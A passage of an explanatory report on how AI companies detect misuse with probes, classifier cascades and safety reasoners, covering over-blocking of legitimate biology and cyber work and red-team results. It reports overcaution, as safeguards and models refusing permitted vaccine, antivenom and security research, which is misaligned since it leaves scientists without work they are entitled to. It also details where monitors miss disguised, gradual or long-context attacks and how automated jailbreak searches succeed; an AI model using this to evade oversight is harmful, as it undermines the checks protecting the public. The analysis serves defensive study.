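OpenAI applies this system only to what it calls "higher risk use cases". In those cases, the system also passes worrying conversations to the other arrangement's upper-tier model.

That other arrangement covers every conversation. Its lower tier is a set of fast topical classifiers that check whether content relates to one of the specially protected areas, not whether it is harmful. A student's question about how bacteria grow or a programmer's question about a security update could be on topic. Some of these classifiers use activations, while others are updated versions of those OpenAI used with GPT-5.5 and earlier models. A flag from any of them sends the content to the upper tier.

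The upper tier is a safety reasoner, a language model trained to reason through a written policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI compares it to gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight model of this kind. The reasoner checks whether the answer fits a category in a threat taxonomy, a classification of the kinds of help that could contribute to serious harm, and blocks the answer if that category is high-risk. It also blocks some dual-use help that Astra's own training would allow.

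Escalating on any single flag makes the lower tier hard to evade. If two topical classifiers each catch 90% of the relevant content and their misses are independent, together they catch 99%. Their false alarms also add up, but an unnecessary escalation uses some computation, and the reasoner still makes the final decision.

Anthropic's first stage screens for harm, while OpenAI's screens for subject matter. Cunningham and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that their probe targets jailbreak attempts from the start. A subject filter has the easier task and probably needs less maintenance. If OpenAI changes which virology it permits, only the reasoner has to change, because the filter still detects whether a conversation is about virology. Iris, by contrast, has one fixed cyber policy built into its weights, so a rule change could require new labels and a new probe. The drawback of a subject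 filter is that the reasoner must review a lot of legitimate work, which could be expensive for a company with many biologists and security engineers among its customers.

OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline and plausibly dangerous cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators wanted it to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI had not seen in use. Specialists in biology and cybersecurity checked these cases. The tests can show whether the monitor recognises difficult cases, but they include few ordinary conversations, so they cannot measure how often it interrupts ordinary customers.

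### Delay and text already sent

A provider has to decide which customers wait while a detector works. Reflection AI's test setup holds back each token until the probe has scored it, so every customer waits a little. OpenAI's pause is longer but affects only conversations that raise suspicion. If a harmless answer sets off the classifiers, the customer may see the text stall and then continue.

A detector can also run alongside the model without delaying it. OpenAI runs a different monitor this way to detect actions that Astra takes against its user's intentions. That monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes.

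Even in systems that hold text back, blocking stops the rest of an answer but cannot recall the part that the customer has already read. This matters more for an agent, because a command that has run may have changed or destroyed something. One solution is to store the output and check it before the customer sees it or a tool executes it, which Alfano and colleagues count among the strengths of text monitors. The customer then has to wait for the whole check to finish.

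The researchers also measured how early Iris raises its first flag. Their test set contains 2,828 conversations with at least one chunk that their labelling system judged harmful. They set the probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample.

| First alarm from Iris | Harmful conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful chunk | 279 | 10% |
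| Within that chunk | 1,586 | 56% |
| After that chunk | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

In about a third of these conversations, the probe raised no alarm at the first harmful chunk. That chunk may be the user's request, in which case a later flag can still come before the model has given any help. In a replay of recorded attacks, most of the probe's detections came before the answer had begun. Some of the early alarms may also be correct, because the labelling system sometimes overlooked harm. Still, given these figures, a provider cannot count on a probe to stop every answer at the first dangerous sentence.

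### Computing cost

With 64 simultaneous users, Iris reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared a GPU and by 0.6% when it had its own. Alfano and colleagues found that with fewer users, sharing never reduced output by more than 8%.

The 0.6% drop in output with a dedicated GPU doesn't account for the extra hardware. Five GPUs produced 99.4% as much text as four had produced without a probe, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth. If GPUs are scarce, sharing them between the model and the probe is much more efficient. A provider that cares most about response times may still prefer a dedicated GPU, because sharing made customers wait about a third longer for the first token. A dedicated GPU would also be less wasteful if it could score text for several copies of the model. Each figure averages only two 20-minute runs, so a difference as small as 0.6% may be partly noise.

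These costs are for a probe alone. In a cascade, the total is roughly

cost = cost of the probe + (share escalated × cost of checking everything with the second detector)

The second term usually dominates. In the experiments by Cunningham and colleagues, the text classifier accounted for nearly all of a cascade's compute. Lowering the probe's threshold so that it escalated 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would therefore almost double the compute the cascade uses.

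### What the first stage misses

A provider might accept that expense because the second detector checks only what the first one flags. In the invented example, the first check misses an average of 0.5 harmful conversations, and improving the second check would not recover them. The second check greatly reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the recall of the whole cascade to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is less than the recall of either check alone.

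The usual remedy is to lower the first stage's threshold so that it flags more conversations. Suppose this raises the probe's recall to 99% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The cascade then catches 9.4 of the 10 harmful conversations instead of 9.0, but the second check has to examine about 50,000 conversations instead of 5,000. If it still confirms 1% of the false flags, the provider blocks 500 harmless conversations instead of 50. The real number might be lower than 500, since the additional conversations look less suspicious and should be easier to clear. These proportions are close to those Anthropic measured.

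All of this assumes that the second detector is more accurate than the first, which is the usual reason for having one. Alfano and colleagues found that which detector was more accurate depended on the input. In long conversations with agents, Iris was better at finding harmful chunks than three general-purpose language models used as text classifiers. On isolated requests the text classifiers did better, at least at low false-alarm rates. Reflection AI had trained its probe specifically on cyber misuse but had not trained the three classifiers for the task, so a specialised text classifier might have closed the gap. Even so, a provider that puts a weaker detector second will discard correct flags.

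Anthropic's weighted average offers some protection against this. The probe has slightly more than half of the weight, so a very high probe score can keep the final score high even when the text classifier is wrong. With a logit of 5 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the combined logit is 1.4 and the final score is 0.80. The average doesn't help when the probe scores an exchange too low to escalate, because the text classifier never runs on it. To find those cases, a provider needs a check outside the cascade, such as a later review of stored conversations.

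## Telling misuse from legitimate work in cybersecurity and biology

A cascade needs a working definition of misuse, which is hard to write for dual-use work. AI companies have drawn up lists of activities to block, knowing that these lists include a good deal of legitimate work.

### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

Anthropic trains the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026, to distinguish four kinds of cyber request.

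| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of physical systems, writing or spreading malware, hiding from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
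| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evading security software or copying data out of a network, but it blocks requests for help with these techniques because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

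Many security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. According to Anthropic, the difference between legitimate and harmful work in this category is who does it and under what authorisation. A classifier can't verify either from the conversation, so Fable 5 blocks the whole category.

Anthropic sorts requests to find software flaws into two categories by how hard the flaw is to find. If many other models could find it, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find it too, because knowing about the flaw helps defenders more than attackers. If only top experts could find it, the classifiers should block the request. This boundary will move as other companies' models improve. It also seems awkward to enforce, since nobody may know how hard a flaw is to find until the model has found it.

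Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably fine, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work. Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request now has to look very clearly safe to pass. These classifiers do not cover fraud, cheating in games or web scraping, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some such topics.

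### What OpenAI withholds from ordinary users

The GPT-6 Astra system card describes OpenAI's restricted areas only in broad terms. In cybersecurity, the monitor blocks large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents and the development of chained exploits, which combine several flaws in one attack. In biology and chemistry, it blocks help with dual-use laboratory work. The card's examples are troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus, improving a method for growing or modifying a toxin, and scaling up a restricted process.

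OpenAI's own tests indicate how much defensive work this affects. One set of tasks involves writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that an attacker could use a flaw and helps defenders decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% with the settings for verified defenders. On tasks that simulate an attack to test an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. The model can do most of this work, and OpenAI decides whether to allow it largely based on who is asking.

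### Permission in cybersecurity, vocabulary in biology

In cybersecurity, a command that is lawful on a client's network can be a crime on a network whose owner hasn't permitted it. A user's claim to have permission doesn't prove it, because anyone can make that claim.

In biology, even the vocabulary of legitimate work can resemble that of misuse. Anthropic gives two examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Experts in these fields routinely use terms for disease and poison, so a detector that reacts to vocabulary will flag them. A better detector could recognise that many of their questions are harmless.

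Better reading will not settle every case, and neither will knowing that a user is a real scientist. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

### Probes that react to keywords

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (April 2026), He, Sel and colleagues examined how much probes rely on alarming words. In both Anthropic's rolling-mean probe and Google's probe, which takes the maximum over windows, a few high-scoring passages can determine the result. The researchers argue that this makes false alarms more likely when harmless text mentions a pathogen or toxin. The false alarms persisted even though Anthropic had already trained its probe on plenty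 of harmless scientific text.

The researchers trained probes on three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2). One of their biology tests compared about 7,000 harmful exchanges with 11,000 harmless ones from ordinary chatbot use. Another used conversations about biology, only some of which broke the rules. The chemistry tests had 895 harmful examples and 3,127 harmless ones, including many exam questions.

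Their remedy changes how the probe learns from a whole exchange. It still averages the logits in windows of 16 tokens, but then takes the eight highest window averages and gives them equal weight:

z_exchange = (sum of the eight highest window averages) / 8

To get a low loss on a harmful exchange, the probe has to give high scores to eight windows instead of one. On a harmless exchange, even the eight most suspicious windows must score low. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one alarming word can still raise the scores of several. The researchers also penalised logits that vary widely among the suspicious windows, but only in harmless exchanges, because real misuse may be scattered, with a request in one place and the details much later. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges as well made the probes slightly worse.

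With Llama 3.1, the remedy improved the biology results from 97.4% to 98.2% on a standard measure, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful exchange above a random harmless one. Most of this small gain came at the low false-positive rates that matter for deployment. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose by 35.55%, apparently in percentage points, like the other gains in the paper. On a measure that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the new probe beat Anthropic's design by 14 to 20 points in biology, depending on the model, and by less than 8 in chemistry.

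The researchers also built a test for keywords. They combined 64 terms associated with biological weapons with 12 innocent settings, such as crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions, and had a language model write a prompt for each pair. A second model rated how suspicious the prompts were, and the researchers kept the 448 it considered clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this test than on the ordinary ones. The new probe beat Anthropic's design by 1.5 points with Llama 3.1 and 2.7 with Qwen3, but ranked second with both models.

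A text classifier that the researchers trained for the task lost about as much accuracy as the probes, so a cascade of the two would keep some of these false alarms. The remedy also doesn't cover every innocent use of such words. For example, most of the probes flagged requests for tips on a computer game about spreading a plague.

Long technical discussions are harder to classify because the remedy looks for sustained evidence, and a virologist's working conversation is full of alarming terms throughout. He et al. acknowledge that their probe still performs worse on such conversations, and suggest combining it with some analysis of the whole discussion. For now, the improvement probably helps scientists who study Ebola less than it helps novelists who mention it once.

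### Routine science and hidden hazards

Complete safeguards make similar mistakes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent, using tasks written by 14 experts. The 61 routine tasks came from published research and often contained alarming words. One was a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. The 46 red-team tasks were fictional and sounded harmless, but analysing the attached data would reveal a hazard.

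Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine science more often than hidden hazards. The two rates were closely correlated (r = 0.91), so the systems differed much more in how often they refused than in how well they told the two kinds of task apart.

Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could start the task. OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. When the researchers asked models only to judge whether a task should be refused, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the red-team tasks, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. Reasoning may therefore help a little, but the filters blocked so many requests that few runs were left as evidence.

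This result is less surprising given the benchmark's design. The experts chose routine tasks with dangerous vocabulary and kept such vocabulary out of the red-team tasks, so a filter that reacts to words was bound to refuse many routine tasks and accept many red-team ones. The benchmark provides little evidence about how often the same filters catch an open request for a weapon. Wintermute and colleagues also don't claim that an ideal system would accept every routine task, since some developers may reasonably want to be stricter than scientific journals. The people behind the benchmark also have a stake in the matter. One of them, Patrick Boyle of the company American Wetware, describes using AI for bioengineering as a daily experience "of frustration" in LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*.

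Models sometimes detect a concealed purpose. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, with wording intended to hide that aim. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.0 never did.

Because providers' filters are closed, outsiders can rarely tell which part of the system caused a refusal. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports a follow-up test of six classifiers that anyone can run, using 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, 76%, but refused 55% of the legitimate work. Its category for weapons of mass destruction fired 34 times on legitimate research and 3 times on threats. Llama Guard caught most of the threats under "Code Interpreter Abuse", apparently because the requests contained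 code or data files. Mistral's Shieldstral gave the routine tasks a higher average score than the threats, so no threshold could have made it useful here.

The follow-up also tested gpt-oss-safeguard, the open-weight model to which OpenAI compares its safety reasoner. It caught 8 of the 33 threats and refused 11 of the 40 routine tasks. In its written reasoning, it often mentioned dual use and then classed the request as legitimate without analysing the data. OpenAI has trained its production reasoner specially, so this result may not apply to it. The six classifiers also had no tools for analysing the data, and most were not designed for biology. The test is better evidence against using a general-purpose safety classifier for this job than against the companies' own systems.

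### Why the tests disagree about over-blocking

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* paints a much milder picture. Its benchmark consists of 542 prompts by experts with doctorates:

- 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to everyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research, which models should discuss only with verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous topics, and models should always answer them.

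SecureBio tested 52 models. They refused from under 10% to almost 100% of the prompts in the two restricted groups, but nearly all of them answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. SecureBio calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode". Most of the mistaken refusals involved harmless questions close to dangerous topics, which suggests that defining the boundary between harmless and restricted questions more clearly could prevent many of them.

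The difference from BioSecBench-Refusal is probably due largely to the tasks. BioTIER asks separate questions, while BioSecBench-Refusal gives agents long jobs that a single refusal can end. If each step had a 2% chance of triggering a filter, independently of the others, a job of 30 steps would fail 45% of the time. A filter that rarely interrupts a student's questions could therefore make a model nearly useless to a scientist with an automated workflow.

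The measure matters as well. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models sets of three protein-design questions that were the same except for the target, which was either a human protein, a protein from a fairly dangerous organism, or one from the most tightly regulated group. The models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the prompts. To see whether they refused the right ones, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's J:

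J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

J is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it didn't detect more of the dual-use prompts. The dual-use prompts were still legitimate research questions, so a high J means that a model is sensitive to the regulated status of the target, not that it recognises bad intent.

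In SecureBio's test, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra with its safeguards refused more restricted requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but also more benign ones. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, so the share that got an answer fell by about half. Mistaken refusals of benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. If SecureBio used all 144 benign prompts, that rise comes from only about five of them, so its exact size is uncertain.

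OpenAI's own biology tests, run on the models without their monitors, show a similar pattern. Astra gave safe responses to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for Sol, and wrongly refused 2.2% of benign ones, up from 1.1%. In both sets of tests, the models became much more cautious, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. Whether that trade-off was worthwhile depends on the ratio of harmless to dangerous requests and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

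### The companies' replies, and who pays for mistakes

Anthropic does not dispute that it blocked too much. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. When a classifier blocks a query, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is weaker at biology. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research content, but has not published how much such content it misses. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't. Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional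 biology research or drug development.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This could slow or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also acknowledged that limiting the model would keep some businesses and agencies from fixing weaknesses in their systems. Both companies present trusted access as the remedy.

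Some users have described how mistaken blocks disrupted their work. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a subscriber says the biology safeguard stopped a research task they had left running overnight before a deadline. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes running into similar restrictions while trying to design a vaccine against Lassa fever, after the Nigerian government had called for one. These individual accounts don't show how common the problem is, but in the second case the restrictions could eventually harm patients as well.

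A mistaken block can also cost the user money. Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifiers block before the model has written anything, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It doesn't charge when its cyber classifiers block a request at that stage. Anthropic gives no figures, but explains that biology was among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, which implies that its cyber classifiers block legitimate requests more often.

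When a safeguard misses real misuse, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the conversation, such as a hospital's patients after a ransomware attack. Unlike customers frustrated by a strict threshold, who complain at once, these people can't complain about a lenient one in advance.

A simple rule shows why a company might still choose to block so much. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the expected harm from answering a harmful one and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Blocking is worthwhile if

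p × H > (1 − p) × C

If H is 10,000 times C, it makes sense to block any type of request when more than about one in 10,000 requests of that type is harmful, even if nearly everyone affected is innocent. The dispute is therefore largely about H, which depends on how much the model's answer adds to what an attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 could give malicious users biological capabilities they could not find anywhere else. That may not last, because SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability, and the most cautious open-weight model it tested refused less than half of the dangerous prompts.

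## How accurate the detectors are in long sessions and under attack

A detector's rates of missed misuse and false alarms depend heavily on how it is tested. A probe that does well on short prompts can fail on long documents, and one that catches nearly every attack in a recorded set may do worse against an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt. The most detailed public results come from Google and Reflection AI, and both cover cyber misuse.

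### Google's probes on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Each long attack combined a harmful request with the code of several software projects. The request came at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The long harmless inputs combined an ordinary coding request with similar material. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

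| Classifier | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with sliding windows (the version Google selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
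| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The ordinary attention probe missed almost nine in ten long attacks and flagged none of the long harmless inputs. Its problem at this threshold was therefore dilution of the harmful signal, rather than the excess false alarms the researchers also describe. Scoring short windows and keeping the highest score cut the misses to 3% without any long training examples. Using long inputs to train the attention probe worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive.

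Taking a maximum can also cause many false alarms. One probe that kept the highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. The selected probe largely avoids this, though it flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary attention probe. The percentages suggest that the test had only about 60 such conversations, so the difference would come from five of them.

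The selected probe missed 26% of conversations that turned malicious only gradually, even though its training data included other multi-turn attacks. It missed 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to conceal their purpose, compared with 8.6% of undisguised requests. It missed only 2.4% of requests that used publicly known jailbreaks, perhaps because these jailbreaks often contain odd text that makes a prompt look more suspicious. A low miss rate on known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch new ones.

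The text classifiers also performed poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the newly disguised attacks. Of the 16 classifiers in the comparison, only one missed fewer than 1% of the known jailbreaks, and it flagged 44% of long harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Combining detectors reduced ordinary errors. In Google's cascade, the probe classifies clearly harmful and clearly harmless inputs and passes uncertain ones to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of inputs, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either detector alone. It can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put cyber misuse probes into Gemini products.

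### Iris on chunks and whole conversations

Google's study tested whether a probe could judge an input. Alfano and colleagues tested whether Iris could also find the harmful parts of a long job by an AI agent. Their test set has 6,282 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. It contains 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. For comparison, the researchers had three general-purpose language models judge each chunk, using the preceding text as context. Of the three, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, caught the most harmful chunks at the looser of two settings.

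At the 5% and 1% settings, each detector flags at most that share of the harmless conversations in a separate validation sample. A conversation counts as flagged if any of its chunks is flagged.

| Result on the test set | Iris | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
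| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 1% setting | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

Iris led Kimi K3 by 20 points on harmful chunks, but it also flagged more harmless ones. It still did better when the two were compared at equal false-positive rates up to 10%, scoring 0.884 to Kimi K3's 0.781, where 0.5 is chance. Iris also had the advantage of learning from the same automated judge that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow.

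Kimi K3 was particularly poor at detecting harmful help from the agent. At the 5% setting, it caught 67.5% of the chunks containing such help, compared with 92.4% for Iris. The gap was smaller on users' harmful requests, where Kimi K3 caught 84.9% and Iris 94.7%. For a provider that wants to stop an agent mid-task, the results on the agent's harmful help probably matter most.

The two detectors were nearly equal on whole conversations at the 5% setting. The harmful conversations contain about nine harmful chunks on average, so a detector can miss several and still flag the conversation. Iris has almost no advantage at this setting for choosing which conversations to review later, but it is better at finding the right place to intervene.

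Moving Iris's setting from 5% to 1% raises the share of harmful chunks it misses from 7% to 35%, and the share of harmful conversations it misses from 6% to 20%. A provider that let the probe block answers without a second check would probably have to accept the lower recall of the 1% setting.

The probes and the text monitors both became less accurate as more text preceded a chunk, but Iris remained the most accurate throughout. Only 29 conversations had chunks with at least 128,000 tokens before them, so the results for the longest conversations are imprecise. Length may not fully explain the drop, because longer jobs may also have involved different kinds of work.

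### Synthetic attacks, real use and ordinary coding

Iris was less accurate on conversations from deployment than on those produced by Reflection AI's automated red team, a difference not visible in the averages. At the 1% setting, it caught 72.7% of the harmful deployment conversations, compared with 92.1% of the red team's. It also wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless conversations in the deployment data, compared with 0.2% in the red-team data. Moving the threshold lowers one of these error rates only by raising the other, so both were higher because the deployment conversations were harder to classify. At the 5% setting the gap in recall is smaller, with Iris catching 92.5% of the harmful deployment conversations and 97.8% of the red team's.

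Training on real examples helped. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe only on red-team conversations and another on a mixture that included deployment and vendor data, using a similar number of chunks. The mixture raised the score on the deployment and vendor tests from 0.698 to 0.836 and lowered it slightly on the red-team tests, from 0.937 to 0.930. Switching from simulated computer environments to real ones lowered the score by only about 0.012, so the artificial choice of conversations apparently hurt the score more than the fake tools did.

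About 45% of the conversations in the deployment data contain harm, so even this data can't be a typical sample of customers. SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, better indicates how often Iris would wrongly flag ordinary users. Of 3,217 harmless sessions, some with more than a million tokens, Iris flagged 18 (0.56%) at the 5% setting and three at the 1% setting. These rates are far below 5% and 1% because the researchers set the thresholds on harmless conversations chosen to be difficult.

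The text monitors flagged even fewer, between zero and three sessions at the 5% setting. They scored each session as a whole or in a few large parts, whereas Iris scored every token and so had many more chances to make a mistake. The comparison helps estimate how many customers each arrangement would disturb, but it doesn't isolate the detectors' accuracy.

On isolated requests, the text monitors did slightly better than Iris at low false-positive rates. The researchers used 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests from CyberSecEval, Meta's set of security tests. At the 1% setting, Iris caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 harmless ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash, one of the text monitors, caught 62.2% and flagged two. On the measure covering false-positive rates up to 10%, the three text monitors scored between 0.877 and 0.893, and Iris scored 0.867. Iris was trained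 on long agent conversations, and a single request has little of the context it normally uses.

Like Reflection AI, the interpretability company Goodfire has built cyber monitors for agents. Alfano and colleagues cite its October 2026 report on training and deploying them for Kimi K3 as an example of a probe integrated into the software that serves a model. The Iris tests use Kimi K3 only as a text monitor, so its scores there don't show how well a probe on its activations would work.

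### A replay of recorded attacks

None of these tests involves an opponent trying to get past the whole system. Reflection AI came closest when it replayed attacks by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attacks on Beam, the model that Iris monitors, trying to produce 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. It succeeded 1,282 times (8.27%).

The researchers ran Iris on the successful attacks at the 5% setting. The probe flagged 1,171 before Beam began its answer and another 24 during the answer, and it missed 87. If every flag led to a block, the attack success rate would fall to 0.56%. Blocking only on flags raised before the answer would lower it to 0.72%, so nearly all of the benefit comes from those early flags.

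The result looks less reassuring when counted by behaviour. Before monitoring, Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. Iris missed at least one success on 16 of them.

A simple formula helps to relate the two results. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Shade made an average of 176 attempts per behaviour. With p = 0.0056 and n = 176, the formula gives 63%, but Shade succeeded on only 16 of the 88 behaviours, or 18%. The remaining successes were evidently concentrated on a few behaviours. If those 16 received the average number of attempts, about 3% of the attempts on them still succeeded, while none did on the other 72. The average rate therefore understates the danger for some behaviours and overstates it for most.

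### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Shade developed its attacks against Beam alone, with no feedback from the Iris probe, so it did not select for attacks that Iris would miss. An attacker facing the combined system could drop the attacks that were blocked and refine the ones that got through, starting from something like those 87 successes. The replay shows that Iris can stop most attacks that beat Beam's own refusals, but not how long it would withstand an attacker trying to beat both. That attacker's success rate would probably be higher than 0.56%.

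The choice of attacks affects the results of a fixed test, as an OpenAI evaluation shows. OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, then gave the same prompts to several generations of models with the production classifiers switched off. GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI notes that the older models' low scores are expected because the prompts were written to defeat them.

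The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from Astra's 97.3%. Training had made Astra resistant to attacks of this kind, and these prompts were not designed to target it. As a useful precaution, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate Astra's training data. This tests whether the resistance extends to an unfamiliar attacker, but that attacker could not adapt to Astra's defences.

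In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the attackers can read the model's answers and change their approach, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. This is closer to the real problem, since someone who wants help with an attack may need only one of many attempts to succeed. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite unlike those in its training. The test covers only the model, but a customer would also face the classifiers.

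Test results also depend on the attacker's skill. Reflection AI ran two automated attackers against Beam, with the same defences and the same 100 harmful cyber objectives. After 256 queries per objective, an older method had succeeded on 54% of the objectives and the company's own newer method on 84%. The newer method needed 30 queries to succeed on half of the objectives, while the older one needed 131. Testing with only the older method would have made Beam seem much safer than it was.

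Public research gives little reason to expect any fixed defence to hold indefinitely. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method that had produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Kramár and colleagues cite earlier work that bypassed most existing guardrails with adaptive attacks and argued that preventing such attacks may be impossible. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

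An adaptive test with unlimited tries may overstate what most real attackers could do. Researchers can often try thousands of attacks without consequences, while a customer who did the same might lose the account. A provider can also retrain its detectors between attempts. But an organised group could use many accounts, keep trying for a long time, and practise on open-weight models first.

### Attacks on GPT-6 Astra

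Before Astra's release, OpenAI tested the model together with its safeguards, starting with jailbreaks that had worked on earlier systems. In cybersecurity, neither these jailbreaks nor systematic variations on established attacks enabled Astra to produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine.

OpenAI's automated search for new techniques found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then put mitigations in place. The search had advantages that an outsider would lack, including access to the model's private reasoning and to the internal safeguard policies. One measured part of the automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours on A100-equivalent GPUs, or roughly 23 years on a single GPU, counting only the computation by the model under attack.

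Four private security firms also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. They had less access than OpenAI's own team but more than ordinary customers, since they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. The criteria first require a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that the policies prohibit. OpenAI then measures how much ability the jailbroken model has lost, because a jailbreak that leaves the model confused is of little use to an attacker. For cyber jailbreaks, it measures this with ExploitBench.

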